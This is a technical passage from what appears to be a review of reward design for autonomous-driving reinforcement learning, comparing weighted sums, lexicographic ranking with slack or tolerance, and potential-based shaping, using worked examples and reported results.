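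Many small gains cannot add up to outweigh one violation here, because the planner ranks each plan separately and never sums rewards across plans. A reinforcement-learning agent that received R at every step would sum them, so small gains could again outweigh a violation. Designers could instead calculate R once, at the end of the drive. The rulebook's order would then hold for drives of any length, but the agent would get no feedback until the drive ended, the same difficulty that led designers to add shaping rewards.

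Chance is another obstacle. The proof compares trajectories whose outcomes are certain, whereas an agent maximises its average return. Suppose the three rules are to avoid collisions, to stay off the hard shoulder and to keep moving. An agent can pull onto the shoulder and stop, which satisfies only the first rule and earns 8.12 points. Or it can drive on in its lane, with a probability p of colliding. It then earns 14.17 points if all goes well and 6.05 if it collides. Leaving the tie-breaker aside, driving on has the higher average whenever

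p < (4.04 + 2.01)/8.12 ≈ 0.75

An agent trained on this reward would accept a 70 per cent chance of a collision to avoid stopping on the shoulder, although the rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first. Veer and colleagues assume that the planner knows how other road users will move, and leave uncertainty to future work.

Increasing a makes the agent more cautious, since the acceptable probability is roughly 1/a, or about one in a thousand at a = 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million would require a to be about a million, which with three rules would make the top weight 10¹⁸. Neural networks usually calculate with about seven significant digits or fewer, so the lowest rule's contribution would be lost to rounding.

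## The case for ranking objectives instead of adding them

A priority order built into a reward can get lost when the agent adds rewards over a drive or averages them over uncertain outcomes. Some researchers therefore keep the objectives separate. Their agents learn a value for each one, such as the risk or progress to expect after an action, and compare actions on the most important objective first.

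Ranking objectives is a form of *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which each step returns a list of rewards, one per objective. One policy *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the *Pareto frontier*, where any gain on one objective means a loss on another. Someone still has to choose one of these policies, and weighting the objectives and ranking them are two ways to do that.

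### Policies that no weights can select

Weights cannot reach every point on the frontier. Suppose three policies have these made-up scores:

| Policy | Safety | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 4 |
| Reckless | 0 | 10 |

If the two weights add up to 1, the moderate policy always totals 4, while the better of the other two totals at least 5. So no weights select the moderate policy, even though neither of the others dominates it. The rule "get at least 4 for safety, then as much progress as possible" does select it. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) lists this limitation among the drawbacks of weighted sums.

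Tossing a coin between the cautious and reckless policies would average 5 on both objectives, which beats the moderate policy. A defender of weights could cite those averages, but half the drives would be reckless.

Tercan and Prabhu (2024) note in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that weighted sums work with standard learning algorithms and can be the better choice if, as Knox and colleagues suggest, every objective has a price.

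### Filtering actions in order of priority

A *lexicographic* order works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) applies a relaxed version to a simulated car at a junction between a major and a minor road. The car chooses among nine actions: braking at three strengths, accelerating at three strengths, keeping its speed, and changing lanes to either side.

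Their agent builds on Q-learning, which estimates a value Q for each action: the return to expect if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. Here each learned objective has its own Q. The four objectives, in order of priority, are:

1. Possible lane changes: a fixed rule removes changes into lanes that don't exist and changes inside the junction.
2. Safety: the agent loses 1 point for a collision, or whenever the time to collision is below 3 seconds and falling.
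3. Traffic rules: it loses 1 point for failing to give way, up to 1 for being in the wrong lane for its turn, and 0.02 for not proceeding when it has right of way.
4. Comfort and speed: a fixed rule prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit and avoids harsh actions.

At each objective, the agent keeps the best remaining action and any other whose value is within a set *slack* of the best. It then considers only those actions for the next objective. During training, the slack was 0.2 for both learned objectives.

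The table below gives made-up values for three actions. Its last column assigns speed a value so that the three can also be added.

| Action | Safety | Traffic rules | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −0.05 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Keep speed | −0.15 | −0.10 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Accelerate | −0.60 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.35 |

The best safety value is −0.05, so the cut-off is −0.25, which rules out accelerating. Of the two remaining actions, the best value for traffic rules is −0.10, so the cut-off is −0.30, which rules out braking. The car therefore keeps its speed, whereas an unweighted sum would make it accelerate. Other weights could correct the sum in this case, but with ranking, no speed value can bring back an action that the safety filter has removed.

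The filters also make the system modular. A designer can write some objectives as fixed rules, as Li and Czarnecki did with two of the four, or reuse a learned objective in a new task. Exploration is also more orderly, because the agent can experiment with traffic rules while choosing only from actions that the safety filter accepts.

### Fewer collisions than the weighted sum

Li and Czarnecki compared a single-value agent, trained on a weighted sum of the same rewards, with two ranked agents. The second ranked agent learned a separate safety value for each of up to 32 nearby vehicles and used the lowest. These are the results over 1,000 random drives:

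| Agent | Collisions | Failures to give way | Wrong lane for a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, one safety value per vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The per-vehicle version also needed about 500,000 training steps to reach a good policy, compared with 3 million for the plain ranked agent. It collided in 3.5 per cent of drives on a roundabout that it had not been trained on. Videos showed that the weighted-sum agent, which had seemed for a while to be improving, had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for all the traffic to clear.

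The comparison favours ranking but does not isolate its effect. The ranked agents had hand-written rules for two objectives, while the weighted-sum agent had to learn everything. Li and Czarnecki also adjusted the safety slack by hand before testing. They tried several sets of weights without much improvement. They concede that a good set might exist, but object that trying each new one requires retraining the agent.

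*Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2021) applies the same approach to driving among pedestrians in CARLA, with one network for each objective.

### What goes wrong with thresholds

The slack applies to every decision, so small concessions add up. Li and Czarnecki's guarantee is that the loss on an objective stays below

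slack / (1 − γ)

With a slack of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit on the total loss is 20 points, or the penalty for 20 collisions. Keeping the total loss below 0.2 would require a slack of 0.002 per decision. Tercan and Prabhu report the same dilemma in earlier research, where slacks small enough for the mathematical guarantees are usually too small to express what people want.

An older version of the method uses a fixed threshold, like "arrive within 30 minutes", instead of a relative one, like "take at most 20 per cent longer than the fastest route". Li and Czarnecki abandoned fixed thresholds partly because they can produce arbitrarily bad policies, even when a policy that meets the threshold exists.

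Tercan and Prabhu show how this happens in a maze. The first objective is to reach the goal, the only place that gives a reward, and the second is to avoid bad tiles on the way. Suppose the goal gives 10 points and the threshold is also 10. With discounting, every action except the final step into the goal is worth less than 10. None of those earlier actions meets the threshold, so the agent chooses among them by the first objective alone and walks over the bad tiles. Without discounting, every action from which the goal is still reachable is worth 10, including walking in circles, so the agent may never arrive.

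Driving agents usually rank safety first, so they may avoid this problem. Another failure, which Tercan and Prabhu credit to earlier work, is more relevant to cars. It arises when an important objective receives rewards or penalties before an episode ends. If a threshold allows two near misses per drive, the right choice at the third junction depends on how many the car has already had. A Q value covers only future rewards, so the agent cannot account for earlier near misses.

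The underlying problem is that Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value from its immediate reward and the value of the best next action. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation does not hold for thresholded rankings, and propose adjusting the policy directly instead. Training first improves the most important objective still below its threshold, then moves to the next, making only adjustments that should not harm the objectives already satisfied. This method can solve two mazes where the older one fails, but not reliably. It succeeded in at least 90 per cent of episodes for 7 of 10 training runs in one maze and 4 of 10 in the other.

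### A negligible gain in clearance

Removing the slack would make the ranking strict again, which is a problem because a parked car is almost always slightly safer than a moving one. If waiting has a risk value of −0.500 and pulling away has −0.501, a car that follows a strict ranking will wait, however much progress it would make by pulling away. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* warns of this failure in learning agents. Learned values also fluctuate during training, so a difference of 0.001 may be only noise.

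Planners that don't learn have the same difficulty. In an example from Halder and colleagues, a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100 beats one with violations of 3.006 and 2. To avoid this, they sort violations into a few levels. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h or 1 km/h could then count as the same level, and exceeding it by 10 km/h as a much higher one.

With a limited number of levels, a strict ranking also fits into a single number, which is impossible in general for continuous scores. In one of their examples, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane and the rules rank avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The number to minimise is

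32 × collision + 4 × lost progress + lane violation

Collision is scored 0 or 1, lost progress from 0 to 6, and lane violation from 0 to 3. After weighting, lost progress and lane violation together add at most 27 to the total, so they never outweigh a collision. Lower totals are better. Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 5, staying in the lane and making little progress scores 20, and a plan that collides scores 48.

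This is a serious objection to the claim that merging objectives always destroys their order. But this number, like Veer and colleagues' formula, ranks plans whose outcomes are certain. A learning agent that minimised the number's average would accept a collision risk of up to 12.5 per cent to gain one level of progress, since 0.125 × 32 = 4.

The choice of levels also matters. If two plans fall into the same level for progress, the lane rule decides between them, which can reverse the order a strict ranking would give. In 10,000 random test problems with eight ranked rules, Halder and colleagues found that finer levels came closer to the strict order. But finer levels also make the planner depend more on negligible differences.

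*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) also reduces a ranked rulebook to a single number, but with an adjustable parameter, and tests the method with five rules on recorded Waymo traffic.

### A ranking with a tolerance

*Beyond Scalar Rewards*, from the same German research centre as several of the rulebook rewards, builds a tolerance into the learning agent. Its five objectives, in order, are safety (no collisions or leaving the road), risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. The agent receives camera and lidar data and, as in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, picks a target speed and a sideways offset for a Frenet trajectory. It chooses between these actions as follows:

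1. One shared network condenses the sensor data, and five small output networks, or *heads*, each estimate returns for one objective. A separate full network for each objective, as Deshpande and colleagues used, would repeat much of the computation.
2. Each head estimates the whole range of possible returns, in the form of *quantiles*. The 10 per cent quantile, for instance, is the return that only a tenth of outcomes fall below.
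3. The agent puts each objective's estimates on a common scale by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. For each objective, it constructs an "ideal" distribution by taking the best estimate of any action at every quantile.
5. It measures how far each action is from the ideal, on average across the quantiles.
6. If two actions' distances differ by no more than a tolerance, they tie on that objective. Otherwise the closer one wins.
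7. The agent works down the hierarchy. A lower objective can settle ties but can never reverse a result from a higher one.

At least one action always survives. If several do, the agent picks one at random.

Here is a made-up example with three actions, two objectives and three quantiles, already on the common scale. The tolerance is 0.2.

| Action | Risk: poor, middling and good outcome | Distance from ideal | Progress: poor, middling and good outcome | Distance from ideal |
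|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.03 | −1.4, −1.3, −1.2 | 2.4 |
| Creep forward | 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Go | −2.6, −0.7, 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.8, 1.2, 1.3 | 0 |

The ideal for risk is 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Going is much further from this ideal than waiting or creeping, so it is ruled out however good its progress. Waiting and creeping differ by only 0.03, so they count as tied. Progress then breaks the tie and the car creeps forward, whereas a strict ranking would have kept it waiting.

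The hierarchy also affects training. The progress head learns the value of each action on the assumption that the higher objectives will accept the next one. Otherwise, its estimates would include progress from dangerous moves that the agent will not make.

### The comparison reduces to an average

The comparison with an ideal reduces to a difference between averages under the formulas in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, although the paper presents it as a way to use the full distribution instead of a single statistic. The ideal is never below any action's estimate, so an action's distance from it is the ideal's average minus the action's average. Subtracting one action's distance from another's cancels the ideal's average. In the example, waiting averages 0.467 for risk and creeping 0.433, a difference of 0.03, as before.

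This matters for safety because an average can hide a rare disaster. An action with risk estimates of 0, 0 and 0 ties with one whose estimates are −2, 1 and 1, although the second could turn out far worse. Any benefit of the method must therefore come from something else, such as the ranking, the common scale or the tolerance.

The team tested a more cautious statistic, conditional value at risk, which averages the worst outcomes. In the densest traffic, 22 per cent of drives succeeded with it, against 46 per cent with the standard comparison at the same tolerance of 0.4. One possible reason for the gap is that this tolerance suited the standard comparison better.

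The common scale may also cause problems. The paper does not specify whether the agent recalculates the mean and standard deviation in each situation. If the agent does, rescaling could magnify trivial differences beyond the tolerance on an empty road, where every action is almost equally safe. The agent would then still choose its action based on a negligible gain in clearance.

### Results at junctions without traffic lights

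The team trained the agents at CARLA junctions without traffic lights and tested them at three junctions they had not seen. The main baseline has one value and learns from a weighted sum of the same rewards. A second baseline has as many heads as the ranked agent but also learns from the sum, which shows whether a larger network is enough to explain any gain. A third learns a separate value for each objective and then averages them. In the densest traffic, the results were:

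| Agent | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 53.8% | 2.6% |
| Weighted sum, several heads | 49.8% | 48.5% | 1.5% |
| Separate values, averaged | 39.1% | 60.4% | 0.4% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| Ranked, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |

The best agent that ranked its objectives also did better in lighter traffic, reaching the goal in 81.6 per cent of drives, compared with 73.7 per cent for the weighted sum. Averaging the separate values did worse than the weighted sum at every traffic density. Keeping objectives apart during learning therefore seems to bring little benefit if the agent merges them again to decide. The test is slightly unfair to averaging, though, because the average gave comfort as much influence as safety, while the weighted sum favoured safety.

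Most of the improvement depends on the tolerance. At 0.4, the ranked agent beat the weighted sum by only 2 points and did worse than the version with several heads. At 0.2, its lead over the weighted sum was 20 points. The team reported no results for tolerances below 0.2, so the best setting may be lower. A test at zero would also have shown whether a strict order leaves the car standing still.

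Enforcing the hierarchy during training had a modest effect. Without it, the agent with a tolerance of 0.2 still reached the goal in 61.2 per cent of drives and collided slightly less often, in 33.5 per cent.

The team trained each type of agent three times, from different random starting points. The standard deviation of the success rate was 18 points for the weighted-sum agent, nearly as large as the 20-point gap, and 4 points for the ranked agent. The ranked agent's consistency is encouraging, but three runs are few for estimating either standard deviation.

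The ranked agent collides in about one drive in three, so it cannot be called safe. Even under the intersection reward that Knox and colleagues criticised, the acceptable rate is only about one crash in six crossings. The agent crashes twice as often despite ranking safety first, because it can only rank actions by their estimated values. If the safety head fails to predict a collision, the dangerous action passes the filter. The evidence supports only the relative claim that ranking helped this kind of agent at these junctions.

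The separate heads could at least help engineers find such errors. Engineers could record which objective eliminated each action and check whether the safety head had underestimated the danger, which a single merged value would not reveal. The team plan to study this use and leave larger hierarchies to future work. Five objectives are far fewer than the roughly 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimated for a full traffic code.

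### Who decides the order

In these experiments, the researchers chose the order themselves, and their choices differed even within one research centre. *Balancing Progress and Safety* gave risk and progress equal weight in 2025, while *Beyond Scalar Rewards* put progress two levels below risk in 2026. Even if regulators set the order, as Censi and colleagues propose, someone would still have to choose the tolerance, and few people could say whether 0.2 standard deviations of estimated risk is an acceptable concession.

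In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues criticised Li and Czarnecki's method because it cannot give two objectives equal rank and requires hand-tuned thresholds. A preorder solves the first problem. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a weighted sum as a preorder in which all rules are equally important, and a strict ranking as one in which every rule is above or below every other. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* tested a version that left risk and lane keeping unranked relative to each other. That version reached the goal in 64.2 per cent of drives in the densest traffic, about the same as the full ranking. Someone still has to tune the tolerance by hand, since it serves the same purpose as the old thresholds.

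Unranked objectives also give the agent no reason to prefer one option over another. Halder and colleagues raise this issue for planners that use preorders, and they use a complete ranking in their own planner. The agent in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* chooses between such options at random, which could make it switch between two reasonable manoeuvres from one decision to the next.

A fixed order may also fail in unusual situations. Halder, Christ and Althoff give the example of a car that has to cross a red light to avoid blocking an emergency vehicle. The car stays put if obeying the light always ranks higher, but if making way always ranks higher, it might cross when it could have pulled over a few seconds later. Designers can add conditions to the rules, but Halder and colleagues argue that listing every possible conflict in advance is often unmanageable. They would use their ranked planner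 only when no plan satisfies all the rules. A remote safety operator or an automatic checker would then have to approve the plan. Without approval, the car would carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

Other researchers reject a fixed order and let the user choose the trade-off while the car is driving. Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, train a single camera-based policy that takes a list of preferences as an extra input. During training, the agent reuses past experiences paired with different preferences, so it learns to drive in many styles. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does something similar for lorries, with weights for safety, time and energy use.

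Adjustable weights suit matters of taste, such as how quickly to accelerate. They are harder to defend for safety because the people at risk include cyclists and other drivers who have no say in the settings. They also have the same limits as other weighted sums, such as being unable to select the moderate policy in the earlier example. A preorder could combine ranking and weighting, with safety ranked above everything else and passengers setting the weights for speed, energy use and comfort.

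## The case for separating expert knowledge from the objective

Weights and rankings specify which outcomes matter most, but not how an untrained agent can achieve them. Experts could help, since they know that a car should usually stay near the middle of its lane and leave a gap to the vehicle in front. Most published reward functions reward these habits directly, which makes the advice part of the goal. Two techniques avoid this. Potential-based shaping gives the advice as bonuses and penalties that cancel out over a drive, so the best policy stays the same. Hard constraints move safety knowledge out of the reward and into software that limits what the agent may do.

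### Hints that cancel out

A *potential* Φ is a number that a designer assigns to each state to indicate how promising it is. Whenever the car moves from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives the true reward plus a hint:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains points by moving to a more promising state and loses them if it returns. If the potential is minus the distance from the lane centre in metres, and there is no discounting, a car that moves 1.5 metres off centre to avoid an erratic driver loses 1.5 points and regains them when it comes back. An ordinary lane-keeping penalty would keep subtracting points for as long as the car stayed away from the centre.

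Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that hints of this form never change which policies are best. The reason is visible when the hints are added up over a drive of T steps, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second −γΦ(s₁), so Φ(s₁) disappears. The same happens to every potential except the first and the last, which leaves

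γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every state in which a drive can end has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). That number depends only on where the drive started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The policies therefore keep their order, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. This holds however traffic behaves and however bad the potential is, but the γ in the hint must be the discount factor that the agent trains with.

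In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) gives another proof using the Bellman equation. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

Potential-based shaping is the only safe choice for designers who know nothing about how the environment responds. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any shaping reward guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged must be equivalent to a potential-based one.

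### Driving in circles

Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lacked this form. In one case from 1998, which Klassen quotes, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

A car could learn the same behaviour. Suppose its destination is 300 metres away and it earns 100 points for arriving. A naive progress bonus gives 0.1 points for every metre closer and subtracts nothing for moving away. One lap of the block takes the car 100 metres closer and then 100 metres further away. The potential-based alternative uses Φ = −0.1 × distance to the destination. Neither version discounts future rewards.

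| Drive | True reward | Naive bonus | Potential-based hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the destination | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 laps, until time runs out | 0 | 200 | 30 |
| 20 laps, then to the destination | 100 | 230 | 30 |

With the naive bonus, a car that circles until time runs out gets 200 points, while a car that drives straight to the goal gets 130. With a potential-based bonus, each lap adds and subtracts 10 points, so all three drives receive the same 30 points in hints.

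The second drive receives its 30 points on the last step. When time runs out, the car is back at the start, where the potential is −30. Because the drive ends there, the rule about end states replaces −30 with 0, which adds 30 points. The car must receive these points even though it ran out of time, because otherwise only the cars that arrived would get them, and the hint would have raised the reward for arriving from 100 to 130. Müller and Kudenko stress that the rule covers training episodes that a time limit cuts short, which designers can easily overlook.

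### A potential in name only

The audit by Knox and colleagues found that few driving papers declare their shaping terms. Even when a paper calls a term potential-based, the formula is still worth checking.

Wu, Huang and Lv (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, trained an agent to steer past parked cars and pedestrians in CARLA. They cite the potential-based scheme for one of their reward terms, but the formula they print is

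r = x_target − x_car

This term is the remaining distance along the road, not a change in potential. If the units are metres, a car 50 metres from the target receives 50 points at that step and a car 10 metres away receives 10, so the reward is larger the further the car is from its target. If Φ were minus the remaining distance and there were no discounting, a metre of progress would earn one point and standing still would earn nothing.

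The damage was probably limited because a conventional controller set the speed and the agent only steered. The agent could not collect points by stopping, so the term worked mainly as a bonus for every step without a crash. The printed sign may be a mistake, but the opposite sign would also change the objective. The agent would then lose points at every step until the episode ended, and an early collision would stop the losses.

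### A potential built from ranked requirements

Potential-based shaping can also make use of priorities. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, divide a task's requirements into safety, target and comfort, in that order of importance, and calculate a potential from them automatically. Their main example is a car that has to complete one lap of a walled track. Its potential is

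Ψ = s + s × p + s × p × (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄ + c₅)

Safety s is 1, but becomes 0 if the car hits a wall. Progress p is the fraction of the lap completed. The five comfort scores, each between 0 and 1, cover staying near the centre, keeping above a minimum speed, keeping below a maximum speed, steering gently and changing the controls smoothly. The true reward is 1 for completing the lap and 0 otherwise.

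Halfway round, with comfort scores that add up to 4, the potential is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5. Hitting a wall sets s to 0, which reduces the potential to 0. Designers don't have to choose weights, since each requirement's score is multiplied by the scores of the more important ones.

The order of target and comfort is less strict. At the halfway point, completely failing one comfort requirement lowers the potential by 0.5. To gain that much, the car would have to drive another tenth of the lap with its comfort scores still adding up to 4.

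The team tested the method on the lap and on a second task in which the car follows another vehicle. They compared it with a reward designed by experts and with two weighted sums, one with equal weights and one that halved the weight from safety to target and again from target to comfort. These are the shares of test drives that met the safety requirements, and the shares that also reached the target:

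| Reward | Lap: safe | Lap: safe and completed | Following: safe | Following: safe and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert design | 74% | 74% | 97% | 97% |
| Equal weights | 99% | 69% | 74% | 73% |
| Decreasing weights | 96% | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| Hierarchical potential | 97% | 73% | 100% | 99% |

On the lap, the hierarchical potential did about as well as the weighted sums. In the car-following task, it did clearly better than both weighted sums and slightly better than the experts' reward. Two other methods that derive rewards from logical formulas completed at most 32 per cent of laps and 12 per cent of car-following drives. The team did not test the same hierarchical score as an ordinary reward, so it is unclear whether the ranking or the potential-based form was responsible.

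*HPRS* (Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to eight simulated tasks and ran the two driving policies on one-tenth-scale model race cars. The cars used lidar and a speed estimate to choose a target speed and steering angle ten times a second. They drove a full lap and followed another car, but the paper gives no failure rates for these physical tests. It reports good results with up to seven requirements and describes handling larger numbers of conflicting requirements as an open challenge.

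### Why did the comfort terms matter?

In the 2021 experiments, the team also trained agents without the comfort requirements. The comparison gives the share of time for which each requirement held:

| Requirement | With comfort terms | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Lap: below maximum speed | 99% | 36% |
| Lap: smooth controls | 70% | 32% |
| Lap: above minimum speed | 48% | 89% |
| Following: below maximum distance | 90% | 61% |
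| Following: above minimum distance | 55% | 85% |

Berducci and colleagues conclude that the comfort terms helped in every task. The terms did make the driving smoother and slower, but they also made the following car spend much more time below its minimum comfortable distance from the vehicle ahead. This is a worrying side effect of a requirement meant to prevent it.

These large differences are also puzzling because the true reward is given only for finishing. If the guarantee held exactly, the comfort terms would cancel out and could not affect which policy is best.

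The discount factor may be part of the explanation. The team's formula is Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s), without γ, and their proof covers only undiscounted returns, but the 2021 paper lists a discount factor of 0.99 for training. An agent that gains one point of potential now and loses it 100 steps later therefore has a net gain of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63 points, because discounting shrinks the later loss. With γ in the formula, it would gain nothing. The formula also leaves a completed lap with a potential of up to 7 instead of 0, which is large compared with a true reward of 1. Unfinished training could also account for some of the differences.

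These departures from the theorem may well have benefited passengers. Comfort is an outcome they care about, and it doesn't belong in a potential. Under exact potential-based shaping, a sudden jolt lowers the potential, but the agent recovers the lost reward as soon as the jolt ends. A designer who wants the agent to avoid jolts therefore has to penalise them in the true reward.

### The best policy and the trained policy

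The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy, but training may never reach that policy. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent that receives potential-based hints makes the same updates as one that receives no hints but starts with the potential as its estimate of each action's value. A poorly chosen potential can therefore start the agent off in the wrong direction.

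Even with a perfect potential, an agent can fail to learn. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the true value of each square. The best move then always earned 0 and every other move earned less. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but when they were 1 or −1, it had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. If the estimates start too high, even the best move earns less than expected, so the agent keeps trying everything else. If they start too low, the first mediocre move can look better than all the untried ones, so the agent repeats it.

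Discounting causes a related problem on long routes. Suppose the potential is the number of metres driven, γ is 0.99, and a car has covered 200 metres. If it drives another metre in the next tenth of a second, its hint is

0.99 × 201 − 200 = −1.01

The car is making good progress at 36 km/h but still receives a hint of −1.01, and it would have to exceed about 73 km/h to receive a positive one. Standing still would earn −2, so the hints do favour driving on. But an agent early in training that compares −1.01 with an initial estimate of zero will treat driving on as a mistake. Müller and Kudenko prove that every continuous potential gives some misleading hints of this sort.

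They propose adding a constant to the potential everywhere except in end states. The constant depends on the agent's initial estimates and the usual reward per step, and it does not change which states have higher potential. In theory it cannot change the best policy, but in their experiments it often determined whether the agent learned anything. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, only two of the constants they tried led to reliable success. In Cart Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, every negative constant ruined performance, while zero and the positive constants worked well.

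The constant can also cause a problem by making the potential strongly negative, which gives the agent a large bonus for ending an episode, like the 30 points for running out of time in the earlier example. In one version of the grid task, some agents learned to return to a square where the time limit had once cut an episode short. Unlimited training would eventually correct this, but the experiment ended first.

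These are small problems compared with driving. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most studies that report faster learning from potential-based shaping used similarly simple tasks, while most successful robots learned from direct rewards. Engineers who prefer ordinary shaping can reasonably argue that a guarantee about the best policy matters little if training with direct rewards produces a better policy. That argument is weaker if nobody checks how the direct rewards have affected the objective.

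### Hints from a vision-language model

Someone still has to design the potential, and for city driving that is hard. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, hand the job to a model that understands both images and text. Their method has four steps:

1. The agent explores, and the system stores images of what happens.
2. A small vision-language model receives pairs of images and a description of the goal, and judges which image is closer to it.
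3. A second network learns to give each image a score that agrees with these judgements.
4. The system squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 0.9 and uses them as the potential, with 0 for end states.

The potential has an upper limit of 0.9. Reaching the goal earns 1, and the agent's potential is subtracted when it arrives, so the final step still earns at least 0.1. The cycle repeats during training, so the potential improves as the agent reaches new situations. The guarantee still holds when the potential changes.

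Other researchers have used such judgements directly as the reward, so a model that misjudges the images can teach the agent the wrong task. When the judgements are used as a potential, the same errors can slow learning but cannot make a wrong policy the best one. This tolerance for errors lets Müller and Kudenko use smaller and cheaper models. They report that agents learned from less experience in two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. The method may not carry over to traffic, where which of two similar scenes is safer may depend on a cyclist's speed, which a single image doesn't show.

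Potential-based shaping cannot fix a flawed true reward. Under the earlier reward of 1 point per kilometre with a collision penalty of 4, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip earns one point more than staying parked. Any potential shifts both returns by the same amount, so crashing still scores higher. It would have prevented the first flaw on the audit's list, unsafe shaping, but not the wrong preference order or the wrong risk tolerance.

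### One accident in a million

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues that no choice of collision penalty can ensure safety when accidents are very rare. Five years later, Wu and colleagues wrote that collision avoidance should ideally be a hard constraint, but they considered this hardly possible in reinforcement learning and gave collisions a large penalty instead.

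In this argument, a drive without an accident scores between −1 and 1, depending on factors such as how well the car overtakes, and a drive with an accident scores −r. If accidents happen with probability p, they lower the average score by p × r. If p × r is very small, the agent can gain more by overtaking recklessly than it loses through the extra accidents. To deter accidents that happen at a rate of p, the penalty r therefore has to be well above 1/p.

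For one accident in a million drives, r must be more than a million. The problem is what such a penalty does to the scores. Their variance is roughly

p × r² = 0.000001 × 1,000,000² = 1,000,000

so the standard deviation is about 1,000, while the best and worst accident-free drives differ by only 2 points. Suppose the agent updates its policy after every 10,000 drives. About 99 per cent of these batches contain no accident and give no sign that accidents exist. A batch with one accident has its average lowered by 100 points, which drowns out everything the agent could have learned about overtaking. Averaging away the noise, so that the typical error is 0.1 points, would take 100 million drives.

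A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the usual score, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. An agent also has to complete a million drives, on average, before it experiences one accident, and they want a rate closer to one in a billion.

The argument has lost some of its force since 2016. Xiaomi's DriveZero planner trains in up to 196,608 simulated worlds at once, so an accident that happens once in a million short drives would appear about once every five rounds. One that happens once in a billion would take more than 5,000 rounds. Simulators can also produce dangerous situations far more often than real roads do. The calculation assumes that the agent learns about danger only from accidents, but a penalty for a short time to collision gives it feedback on ordinary drives. That penalty is another hand-designed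 term that can distort the objective, though, and an accident rate measured in simulation is reliable only if the simulated traffic is realistic.

### Learned goals and a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that safety should stay outside the learning process. They split the policy into two parts. A neural network learns to choose what they call *Desires*, and a conventional planner, which does not learn, finds a path that fulfils them as far as safety permits.

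The Desires consist of a target speed, a lateral position on the road and a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it. The planner turns each into a penalty. If the label is "give way", the car should reach the crossing point of the two paths at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle. If the other vehicle gets there after 0.4 seconds and the car after 0.6, the penalty is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.3. If the car arrives after 0.9 seconds or later, the penalty is zero.

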